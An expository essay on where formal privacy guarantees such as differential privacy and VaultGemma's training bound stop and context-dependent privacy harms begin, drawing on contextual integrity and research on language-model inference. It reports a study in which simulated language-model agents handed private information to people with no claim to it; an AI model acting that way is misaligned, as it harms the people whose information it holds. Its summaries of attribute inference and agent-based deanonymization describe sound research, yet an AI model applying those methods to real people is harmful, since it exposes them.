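# Where formal guarantees stop and norm-dependent harms begin in AI systems

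## Formal guarantees, social norms and the difference between them

A formal guarantee is a mathematically stated property that a system is proven to have under stated assumptions. Engineers use such guarantees to protect personal information in AI systems, including language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text. In everyday life, privacy depends on looser, mostly unwritten expectations about what a doctor, a friend or an employer may pass on and what they should keep quiet.

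*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to show how hard it is to remove a secret from a collection of text. Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and in a separate conversation he tells Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's messages would not remove the secret, because Bob's question about custody still reveals it. Even deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob would leave Bob's message to Charlie, in a conversation that Alice never joined.

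Whether Bob wronged Alice is a separate question that his words alone cannot settle. In a second version of the case, Brown and colleagues have Alice text both friends herself, so Bob's message tells Charlie nothing new. Nobody would object if Alice wrote "Alice is getting a divorce" on an intake form for her lawyer. But most people would call it a violation if an AI assistant with access to her messages put the same true sentence in an email to her employer to explain why she needs Thursday off. *Say Something Else*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, similarly contrasts sharing a detail with a close friend, where it is appropriate, with sharing the same detail with a manager.

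Harm of this sort is norm-dependent, meaning that whether it occurs depends on social expectations in the situation. The same output can be harmful in one setting and proper in another. This is a problem for a specification, the exact statement of the property that designers want a system to satisfy. Let H(x, c) be true when output x causes harm by reaching someone in situation c. For Alice's sentence, H is true when c is the email to her employer and false when c is the lawyer's form. A rule that depends on x alone can't match H in both cases, because it must either block the sentence in both or allow it in both.

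The number of people who already know a fact also does little to show whether it is secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publication, yet as Brown and colleagues point out, the subject stayed secret.

### What a formal guarantee contains

Cryptography provides the model for formal guarantees. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell require an exact definition of security, a precise statement of any unproven assumption, and a rigorous proof that the scheme meets the definition if the assumption is true. The definition must specify what counts as a break and how much power the adversary has (what it can observe or request, and how much computing time is available), but it assumes nothing about how the adversary will use that power. Katz and Lindell call this the "arbitrary adversary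 principle" and justify it on the grounds that nobody can foresee every strategy.

Formal guarantees appeal to engineers mainly because a proof covers attacks that nobody has yet thought of, so long as the attacker stays within the stated limits. Protection without a proof has a poorer record. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, recalls the search logs that the internet company AOL released after replacing user names with random strings and removing obvious identifiers. A newspaper reporter still traced one search history to a particular woman in Georgia. In another case, a researcher found the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymized" medical records by matching them with the voter roll, since both held birth date, sex and postal code. Each release failed because the people preparing it had not accounted for outside information. Differential privacy, the best-known formal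 guarantee for data privacy, limits how much one unit of data can change the probability of any result of a computation, whatever else an attacker knows. Institutions now take such guarantees seriously enough to need help judging them, and the US standards agency NIST has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

A proof is often easier to trust than the definition it relies on. Katz and Lindell describe how their students try to define secure encryption. The students usually start by requiring that no adversary can find the key, but a scheme that sends the message unencrypted, without using the key, would pass. They then require that no adversary can recover the message. A scheme that reveals nine tenths of an employment contract, possibly including the salary, meets this requirement. Hiding every character is still too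 weak, because the scheme could leak whether the salary exceeds $100,000. Students then suggest that the adversary should learn no "meaningful" information, but Katz and Lindell object that different information is meaningful in different applications. The accepted definition avoids the word by requiring that the adversary be unable to compute any function of the message.

So cryptographers dealt with a context-dependent word by protecting everything. They could do this because an eavesdropper isn't supposed to learn anything. Dwork notes that a statistical database is different, because the possible attacker is also a legitimate user who is supposed to learn something from it. Alice's case is closer to the database, since Bob was meant to read her text. Perfect encryption would have protected the text on its way to Bob but would not have stopped him from telling Charlie.

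Dwork notes that people usually associate loss of privacy with a failure to control access to information, its flow, or the purposes for which others use it. Differential privacy arose from the problem of publishing accurate statistics about a group without exposing its members, which remains "even if all these control problems are solved." She assumes that questions of control, including whether a given recipient should have received the information, have already been answered.

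A sound guarantee can also fail to cover a real attack. Katz and Lindell give the example of encryption schemes with valid security proofs that engineers then installed on smart cards. Attackers worked out the key by measuring changes in a card's power consumption during encryption. The definition of security used in the proofs did not account for power consumption, and one remedy the textbook offers is to add it.

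### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, who works on information science and ethics at Cornell Tech, gives the most developed account of what a privacy definition would have to include. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) begins with surveillance in public, such as street cameras, shopper cards and records open to anyone. Older theories of privacy offered little against these practices because the information was in some sense already public. Nissenbaum proposed that gathering and spreading information should fit the context and follow its norms of distribution. Her proposal builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which different areas of social life distribute their goods by different rules.

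Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, arranges the theory as four theses, which later writers often call its tenets:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the privacy norms of its context, the shared expectations there about which flows are fitting.
3. A privacy norm has five parameters: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle.
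4. Norms are themselves open to ethical judgment, in light of the interests they affect, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context.

Each thesis adds to the one before, so a reader can accept the early ones without the later ones. The fourth keeps the theory from defending every custom merely because it is old. The CI heuristic is the part of contextual integrity used to judge whether an existing norm or a new information flow is ethically legitimate.

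The first thesis departs from the idea of privacy as secrecy. In cryptography textbooks, Alice and Bob converse while Eve eavesdrops, and if Eve succeeds, security has by definition failed. For Nissenbaum, whether Eve also violates their privacy depends on who she is and what the norms allow. Nissenbaum rejects much talk of "trading" privacy for convenience or safety for the same reason. A tenant who shows a building owner proof of income gives up no privacy, because that flow of information is appropriate in their relationship.

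One of her examples of the second thesis closely resembles Bob's case. People feel angry or disappointed when a good friend reveals the details of their troubled marriage, even if no law forbids it. Norms in her sense may be explicit or tacit, strict or approximate, and they differ between cultures and change over time.

The third thesis is the most useful in practice, and its least familiar term is the transmission principle, the condition under which information may pass. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, compares it to a sluicegate and gives the example of a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver that lets the bank see their credit report. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau Equifax is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the contents of the credit report are the information type, and "with the subject's signed waiver" is the transmission principle.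 Without the waiver, the flow would be different even if the same bank received the same information. Consent is one of many transmission principles, alongside confidentiality, legal duty, purchase and reciprocity. In her view, the common definition of privacy as control over one's own information is too narrow because such control is only one transmission principle.

Alice's two disclosures look like this when written out:

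| Parameter | To the lawyer | To the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alice, as client | Alice, as employee |
| Sender | Alice | AI assistant acting for Alice |
| Recipient | Her lawyer | Her employer |
| Information type | Her pending divorce | Her pending divorce |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Without her consent |

A rule based only on information type cannot distinguish the columns. Nissenbaum requires values for all five parameters because a description that omits one is ambiguous, and two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin support her. Participants who judged short scenarios with varying parameters responded to all five, and different people could fill a gap in a description differently. Such omissions can also be commercially useful. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) observe in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that data brokers have for decades justified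 their dossiers by saying that the records they scraped were public. That justification describes the information but omits the recipient and the conditions.

The theory may need more than five parameters. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked on formalizing it, urged Nissenbaum to add one for how the recipient uses the information, since US privacy rules for health and finance often depend on that. In 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded" that it should be added.

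### What counts as a context

Nissenbaum wrote the 2015 article largely to narrow the meaning of "context", which in ordinary speech can be almost anything. The Obama White House had proposed a right to "respect for context" in 2012, and commenters from industry interpreted the word in ways that suited them, as a technical platform, an industry sector or a company's business model. If the business model sets the context, a company can change what privacy requires by changing its business model. Nissenbaum uses the word to mean a social sphere such as healthcare, education, family life or politics. Each sphere has its own roles (patient, physician), typical activities and norms, and the purposes and values it exists to serve. On this account, a chat window is a platform where many contexts occur, sometimes within minutes of each other.

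By 2019 Nissenbaum thought she had given purposes too little emphasis, and she made them central to what defines a context. A context's purposes explain why a norm deserves protection for reasons beyond the wishes of the person concerned. If patients fear that their records will reach employers or advertisers, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. Ballot secrecy protects individual voters from intimidation, but it also serves democracy, which needs votes that people cast freely. Similarly, Alice's lawyer cannot represent her properly without the facts and is unlikely to get them without a duty of confidence. Her employer needs to know that she will be away on Thursday, but knowing the reason would add little to the purposes of the workplace.

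Purposes can also count against the subject's own preference. Nissenbaum allows that a doctor may properly tell public health officials about a patient's communicable disease over the patient's objection. Engelmann and Nissenbaum write that privacy norms govern flows by "prescribing or proscribing them", so blocking a flow can also breach a norm. If Alice's assistant strips every mention of the divorce from her message to the lawyer, it handles her information wrongly even though it leaks nothing. But withholding information doesn't breach a norm that merely permits the flow, as when Alice is free to tell a colleague about the divorce or not.

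Recent tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, check for both leaks and failures to share needed information. If a test counted only leaks, an agent that shared nothing would score well. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer applications, and an agent succeeds only if it shares what the task requires and withholds what does not belong in that context. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations between two language-model actors, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The actors gave information to rightful recipients who needed it, but also to people with no claim to it.

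Contextual integrity does not always determine whether an information flow is appropriate. A courtroom or a hospital has many more norms than a beauty parlor, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that where no norm governs a flow, its appropriateness may be indeterminate. AI agents could make such gaps common, since they act across many services at once and help to shape the settings in which people form expectations. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an open dispute over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory. One view is that these settings do not yet have well-defined norms for a flow to conform to.

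General-purpose models make the problem harder to avoid. A developer who built a medical records system knew the context before choosing the protection. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that having one chatbot handle both grammar questions and legal worries encourages designers to use the same protection for everything. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models, and more than three quarters proposed methods meant for all uses. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were also meant for all uses.

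The designers of a smart card can extend their definition to cover power consumption, which is a measurable physical quantity. Can a specification also include the expectations that distinguish Alice's lawyer from her employer, so that a proof about the system also proves that the harm will not occur? If it can include only some of them, where does the formal guarantee stop, and who or what has to judge the rest?

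## Differential privacy: what the bound covers

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same computation on datasets that are identical except for one unit of data. If every possible result is about as likely in both runs, an observer who sees the result learns very little about that unit. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. The version that engineers now apply to language models has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). A computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

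Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in one unit of privacy, which might be one message, one document or everything one person wrote. The probabilities come only from random choices inside M. The definition makes no assumptions about the data, so the inequality must hold even for the strangest record in the dataset. S can be any outcome somebody might worry about, such as a trained model that completes "Alice is getting a" with "divorce". The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits decreases in probability as well as increases.

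One unit of data can raise the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε. This limit is an increase of about 11% at ε = 0.1, a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of about 22,000 at ε = 10.

The term δ allows rare exceptions, which can be severe. In the 2023 draft of their NIST guidelines, Near and colleagues describe a program that picks one person at random from n people and publishes that person's record in full. This program satisfies the definition whenever δ is larger than 1/n. Engineers therefore usually choose a δ well below 1/n, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

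### Adding noise to a count

The NIST draft gives the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October. Suppose the owner wants to publish this number with ε = 1, and the unit of privacy is one purchase. Adding or removing a purchase changes the count by 1, which is called the sensitivity of the count. The owner draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, which is 1 here. If the draw is 1.4, the owner adds it to the count and publishes 633.4.

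An observer can compare how likely that figure was if the true count was 632 with how likely it was if the true count was 631. At this scale, the probability density of Laplace noise at distance x from zero is proportional to e^(−x), so the ratio of the two densities is e^(−1.4) to e^(−2.4), which equals e. No other published figure could give a larger ratio, because its distances from 632 and 631 can differ by at most 1. The noisy count therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The published figure is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the owner would need noise ten times as large, and that margin would grow to 30.

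The draft then supposes that one customer bought 610 of the 632 lattes. An adversary who knows everyone else's purchases wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Noise of about 3 can't hide the difference. The guarantee still holds because it covers a single purchase, and these two possibilities differ by at least 170 purchases. To protect the customer, the owner would have to count at most k purchases per person and scale the noise to k. With k = 10, and assuming nobody else bought more than ten, the owner would report roughly 32 lattes, give or take 30. Near and colleagues consider the unit of privacy in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε.

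### From a count to a language model

Training a neural network consists of many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each training example, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would make the model fit that example better. The usual private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), treats these gradients much as the owner treated the purchases:

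1. Select a random batch of examples, giving each the same chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that exceeds a fixed length C to length C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the model.

Clipping limits how much any example can contribute, so the noise can be made large enough to mask even the most unusual one. Each step adds to the total privacy loss. Under the simplest rule, which adds the ε values, ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. For thousands of noisy steps, finer accounting gives a much smaller total than addition but requires a nonzero δ.

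After training, nothing anyone does with the model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the training data again. This property is called post-processing. For a language model, it means the same bound covers every answer to every prompt, including prompts nobody anticipated.

### What ε means for a secret

A bound on the probabilities of results also limits how far a result can move an observer's beliefs. If we ignore δ, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the result can multiply the odds of a hypothesis by at most e^ε. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice is divorced, and that only one unit in the training data would differ if she were. With ε = 1, the odds can rise from 1 to 99 to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

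Now suppose five people's messages carry the secret, and each person's messages are one unit. Removing the five units one at a time changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e each time, or e^5 (about 148) in all. The odds can now reach 148 to 99, so the observer's belief can rise to at most about 60%. In general, a guarantee of ε for one unit is a guarantee of kε for k units together.

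| Units that carry the secret | Ceiling with ε = 1 | Ceiling with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 36% |
| 3 | 17% | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

All of these start from a belief of 1%. The allowance for exceptions, δ, grows too. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) uses a group rule for people who contribute several examples. Under that rule, δ for five units at ε = 1 is about 86 times its value for one.

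How well differential privacy protects a secret depends on how easily an observer could already guess it. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that a long secret is partly protected by its length. A random 40-bit key has about one chance in a trillion of being guessed, and multiplying that by e^10 still leaves only one chance in 50 million. The same factor, applied to the odds, can raise a 1% suspicion about someone's marriage to 99.6%. Differential privacy therefore protects passwords much better than it protects facts that friends already half suspect.

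### Text has no natural unit

To check whether a guarantee covers a particular harm, the NIST draft recommends writing down the two situations that an adversary wants to tell apart. If the datasets for those situations are neighbors, the guarantee applies. Applied to Alice's divorce, the test compares a dataset that contains her text to Bob, his question about custody and his message to Charlie with a dataset that contains none of them. Whether these are neighbors depends on the unit:

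| Unit of privacy | Traces of the divorce outside Alice's unit |
|---|---|
| One message | Bob's question and his message to Charlie |
| Everything one person wrote | Bob's question and his message to Charlie |
| Every conversation a person took part in | Bob's message to Charlie |
| The secret itself | None |

Brown and colleagues use examples like this one to argue against differential privacy for text. They accept the mathematics but object that the definition requires somebody to divide the data into units, and that private information in language doesn't stay within any division an engineer can draw in advance. Near and colleagues make a similar point in the NIST draft, warning that for text, images and video a meaningful unit may be "difficult or impossible" to define.

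Standard DP-SGD protects single examples. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains how to extend this protection to users by keeping only a limited number of examples from each. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) warns that simply applying the group privacy rule to people with many records requires so much noise that the model performs much worse.

*It's My Data Too* (2025) goes further and assigns each email or text message to several people, since it may contain sensitive information about its recipients as well as its sender. Bob's reply to Alice would then count as both Alice's and Bob's. If Bob wrote to Charlie about Alice, the message would still count as only Bob's and Charlie's unless somebody recognized that it was about her.

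Overlapping claims on the same example can also mean discarding much of the data. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) considers a method for reducing noise that would require splitting users into separate groups and using only examples whose users are all in the same group. One of its test cases is a dataset with one example for every pair of users. Splitting those users into ten equal groups would discard about nine tenths of the examples.

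A dataset can contain secrets about people who contributed nothing to it. Brown and colleagues found an example in the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail became a standard research dataset. An employee had sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. She wrote nothing in the dataset, so removing her data would change nothing, and a guarantee that covered only her data would not protect the number. A guarantee for everything her husband wrote would protect it only if nobody else repeated it.

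Their third objection is to the group rule, under which the guarantee weakens as more units carry the same information. This is reasonable for statistical patterns, which a useful model has to learn. But a secret can stay sensitive however many people share it, as with the Panama Papers or a company credit card number that more than a hundred employees use. With ε = 1, the bound is almost worthless once ten people share the secret.

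Ideally, they write, a model would have "secret-level" differential privacy, so that it would be insensitive to the removal of any piece of private information, wherever it appeared. To apply this to Alice, somebody would need to know that a question about custody reveals a divorce, and that the "she" in another conversation is Alice. Standard differential privacy avoids such judgments about context by treating all content alike, but a secret-level guarantee would require them.

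*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) describes a method that can be used once somebody else has made those judgments. The method gives each secret its own level of protection, bounds the probability that an attacker can reconstruct it, and limits how often it appears in the training data. This suits a list of account numbers, but to limit how often Alice's divorce appears, an engineer would first need to find every mention of it. The method also assumes that the existence of each secret is public, but the existence of a secret about her marriage may be most of what Alice wants to hide.

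Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public, and should personalize a model only with the user's own data and for that user's own use. This doesn't avoid the problem of context either because, as they acknowledge, much of the text on the open web was never intended for everyone and is difficult to separate from the text that was.

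### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, though its one billion parameters made it small for a language model. Developers often apply DP-SGD only in a final round of fine-tuning. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), warns that this can create "a false sense of security", because the model may already have memorized personal details from its much larger original dataset.

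VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or word fragments. Google's engineers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so the number of sequences, n, was roughly 12.7 billion, and δ is slightly above 1/n. A δ that large would be alarming for a program that publishes one record at random. It matters less here because, according to the NIST draft, the exact δ is less critical for the forms of differential privacy normally used with Gaussian noise, where protection does not fail by exposing a whole record.

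Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", and its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. They add that protecting each user, rather than each sequence, would be better where data map clearly to users.

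For a person in the training data, the guarantee depends on how the text about them was split and copied. Suppose that Alice's divorce appears in one blog post that fits within one sequence. An observer who initially gives the divorce a 1% probability can raise that to at most 6.9%. If the post crosses the boundary between two sequences, the limit becomes 36%. The engineers also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and counted each copy as a separate unit. Seven copies of one post would raise the limit above 99.9%, even if no one else had mentioned the divorce.

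VaultGemma appears to leak much less than the bound permits. Google's team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, exact or approximate, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. But the test measures only near-verbatim copying, so a model that revealed Alice's divorce in its own words would pass.

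In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts about fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε of 13 or less it learned nothing even at that rate. So a secret that five people mention may be much safer than the group bound suggests. But the facts were in short artificial sentences, and the experiment measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer. An attacker looking for a slight shift in the model's behavior might need fewer repetitions.

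The protection reduces performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, against 39.8 for Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size without differential privacy. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the scores were 39.1 and 61.0. Google's researchers describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

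Ramesh and colleagues measured how much factual accuracy models lose under differential privacy by having them write encyclopedia articles and checking each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles didn't exist when it was trained. They also found that private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn, rather than simply leaving it out.

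### The case for a narrow promise

Defenders of differential privacy can accept nearly all of this and still recommend it, because its promise was always about the effect of contributing data. The NIST draft imagines a person in two worlds, one where she has a phone, a credit card and social media accounts, and another where she lives in a remote cabin and nobody knows she exists. Differential privacy makes any result of the analysis about equally likely in both worlds. It doesn't cover what others can work out about her without her data, for example from general patterns, and a method that blocked all such learning would leave nothing useful to publish.

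Within those limits, the guarantee doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker knows or will try. AOL's staff had to decide which parts of a search log could identify someone, and they got it wrong. Developers using DP-SGD don't have to make that decision, so Bob's question about custody, which a human reviewer might well overlook, gets the same protection as a message containing the word "divorce". Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee holds however the records in a dataset are related.

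Composition is an equally strong argument for differential privacy. People's data pass through many systems, and an attacker can combine what each one releases. With differential privacy, an organization can add up the privacy losses from each release and stop when they reach a chosen limit. Removing names provides no such measure of loss, which is one reason a release that looks harmless can become dangerous when another appears. However, the total covers only differentially private releases, and the NIST draft warns that it offers no protection for exact statistics published from the same data.

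An engineer who thinks that a sequence is too small a unit can choose a user or a whole organization instead, which requires more noise. The choice is at least visible, so others can criticize it. The theorem also lets us calculate that Alice's ceiling rises to 60% when five people carry her secret, whereas nobody can calculate a ceiling for a model trained without differential privacy. Brown and colleagues agree that training with differential privacy is better for the user than training the same model without it.

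This is a good defense of the mathematics but a weaker one of the label "privacy-preserving". Bob can use the guarantee to decide whether to let a company train on his messages, because it limits what his own contribution could reveal. If Alice is worried that the model will disclose her divorce, she needs to know what Bob, Charlie and everyone else contributed, and she has no say in their decisions.

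Claims about differential privacy need careful wording. NIST (2025) presented the final guidelines as a way to evaluate the promises "made (and not made)" when organizations use the method. In an example from NIST's news release, a software vendor might guarantee that nobody can ever re-identify a person in its database. Under the draft guidelines, a buyer would ask for ε, δ and the unit of privacy, then check the software, the security of the raw data and how the vendor collected it, because a breach of the original records makes the guarantee irrelevant.

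The draft calls an ε of 1 or less conservative and warns that values approaching 20, which some organizations have used, don't always provide meaningful protection. By that standard, VaultGemma's ε of 2 is fairly strict. But for someone who appears on many web pages, the bound also depends on k, the number of sequences that mention her secret, and k can't be determined from the published guarantee.

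## Harm from inferred facts

A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises premiums for smokers, including a woman called Mary. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, points out that Mary pays more whether or not her records were in the study. The finding itself harmed her, which does not violate differential privacy because the guarantee limits only the effect of including her data. Dwork intends the guarantee to allow such findings, since the purpose of the study was to learn them, and Mary also benefits when she hears of the result and joins a program to quit smoking.

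To charge Mary more, the insurer needed the study's general rule and the fact that she smokes. It learned that fact elsewhere, perhaps from her application form or from shopping records it bought from a data broker. Many people would accept the use of the form but object to the use of the shopping records. A guarantee about the study holds in both cases, because no record of Mary leaks from the study in either.

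### Why no useful release can promise more

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger definition, under which access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a useful database cannot meet this definition in general, because an observer may hold outside information.

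In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark alone reveals little, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, the observer can work out that she is 64 inches tall. This is true even if she isn't Lithuanian and isn't in the database.

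Adding noise to the average would not protect Terry Gross. Suppose the average comes from 10,000 women, all between 55 and 79 inches tall. Changing one woman's record can change the average by at most 24/10,000, or 0.0024 inches. With ε = 1, the noise keeps the published average within about 0.007 inches of the true one 95% of the time. The release satisfies a strict standard of differential privacy, and the observer still learns Gross's height to within a hundredth of an inch.

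The general proof replaces the remark about Lithuanian women with an artificial hint. A useful database's answers must contain something its users could not have predicted, and an informant who already knows the data can use that unpredictable part as an encryption key. In the simplest case, the secret is a single bit, 1 if Alice is getting divorced and 0 if she isn't, and the database will publish a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The informant tells the observer only whether the two bits match. On its own, this reveals nothing about Alice, since a match is equally likely either way. Once the database publishes its bit, the observer can work out hers. Dwork and Naor extend the construction to longer secrets and noisy answers, using error-correcting codes so that small differences in the published figures don't spoil the key.

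They concede that such an adversary is "arguably contrived". The theorem proves that a damaging piece of outside information always exists, but it doesn't establish how often real observers hold one. They responded by replacing the absolute guarantee with the relative one that differential privacy provides. Experiments are needed to measure how much an observer can infer in practice, and language models have changed the results.

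### What language models infer from ordinary text

Someone complained online about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on their commute. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver. The model combined a detail from the post with general knowledge, much as Mary's insurer combined her smoking with the study.

The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad test of this ability. The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including location, income, age and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the reference answer 85.5% of the time. The researchers produced those answers by reading the profiles, using search engines for difficult cases, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers.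 The main advance was efficiency, since the models needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers did.

The comments dated from 2012 to early 2016, years before any of these models existed. On the same text, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, a larger one 66% and GPT-4 85.5%. How much can be inferred from a comment therefore depends partly on models built after it was posted, and a safety test against today's models can go out of date even if the text stays the same.

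Removing the obvious clues only partly prevented these inferences. After a commercial tool had masked places, organizations, dates and other details, GPT-4 still identified the location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Across the attributes tested, masking cut accuracy by 41 percentage points where the text more or less stated the answer, but by only 8 points in the cases human readers found hardest.

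Later experiments used private conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then had an open model, Llama 3.3, guess each user's age, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing members of a group and wrongly assigning people to it.

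| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Part of the country score is unsurprising, since Portuguese identified the Brazilians. The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to assume that users who asked technical questions were men and that users with fluent English were American. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

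In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation.

The details that reveal a person's attributes are often concentrated in a few posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to infer the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users after removing their direct statements about either. The model was right 84.6% of the time, counting an age range as right if it contained the true age. On 269 invented users with eight attributes, it scored 86.7%. For a typical real user, the posts the system cited as evidence made up about 3% of the history. Given only those posts, the model still got 52% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. A user could make herself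 harder to profile by deleting a few posts, but she would have to run the attack on her own history to find out which ones.

### From attributes to names

Attributes can also reveal a person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, agents with web search named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide.

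They also tested the agents on a case where the anonymity was real. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of the scientists had described their past research. The agents appeared to identify nine of these 33, although the researchers had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain they were right.

In larger tests, the result depended heavily on what a person had written. When Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, their best method found 45% of the pairs, with wrong matches held to 1% of its answers. An older technique using structured data found 0.1%. Linking people's comments across different film forums was much harder. With wrong matches held to 10%, the method linked 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned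 ten or more.

The attacker puts the target's text in the prompt, so none of these attacks requires that text to be in the model's training data. A sufficiently capable model trained with differential privacy could still learn what hook turns are, since many documents mention them. Deleting the target's data from the training set would not prevent the inference either.

### The data food chain

In the 2019 article that lists her four theses, Nissenbaum compares this kind of inference to a food chain, in which facts lower down feed the facts above them. She retells the legal scholar Ruth Gavison's story of a priest at a party who remarks that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Later a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but a guest who hears both knows that it is this man.

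In a commercial case, the retailer Target analyzed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop records what they buy and still be shocked that it has inferred a pregnancy. According to Nissenbaum, companies defend such practices by claiming that they are entitled to the raw data because customers accepted a privacy policy, that they may buy and sell it like other property, and that nothing they infer from lawfully held data compromises anyone's privacy. If these claims are right, the norms for records of vitamin and toiletry purchases also apply to a pregnancy inferred from those records.

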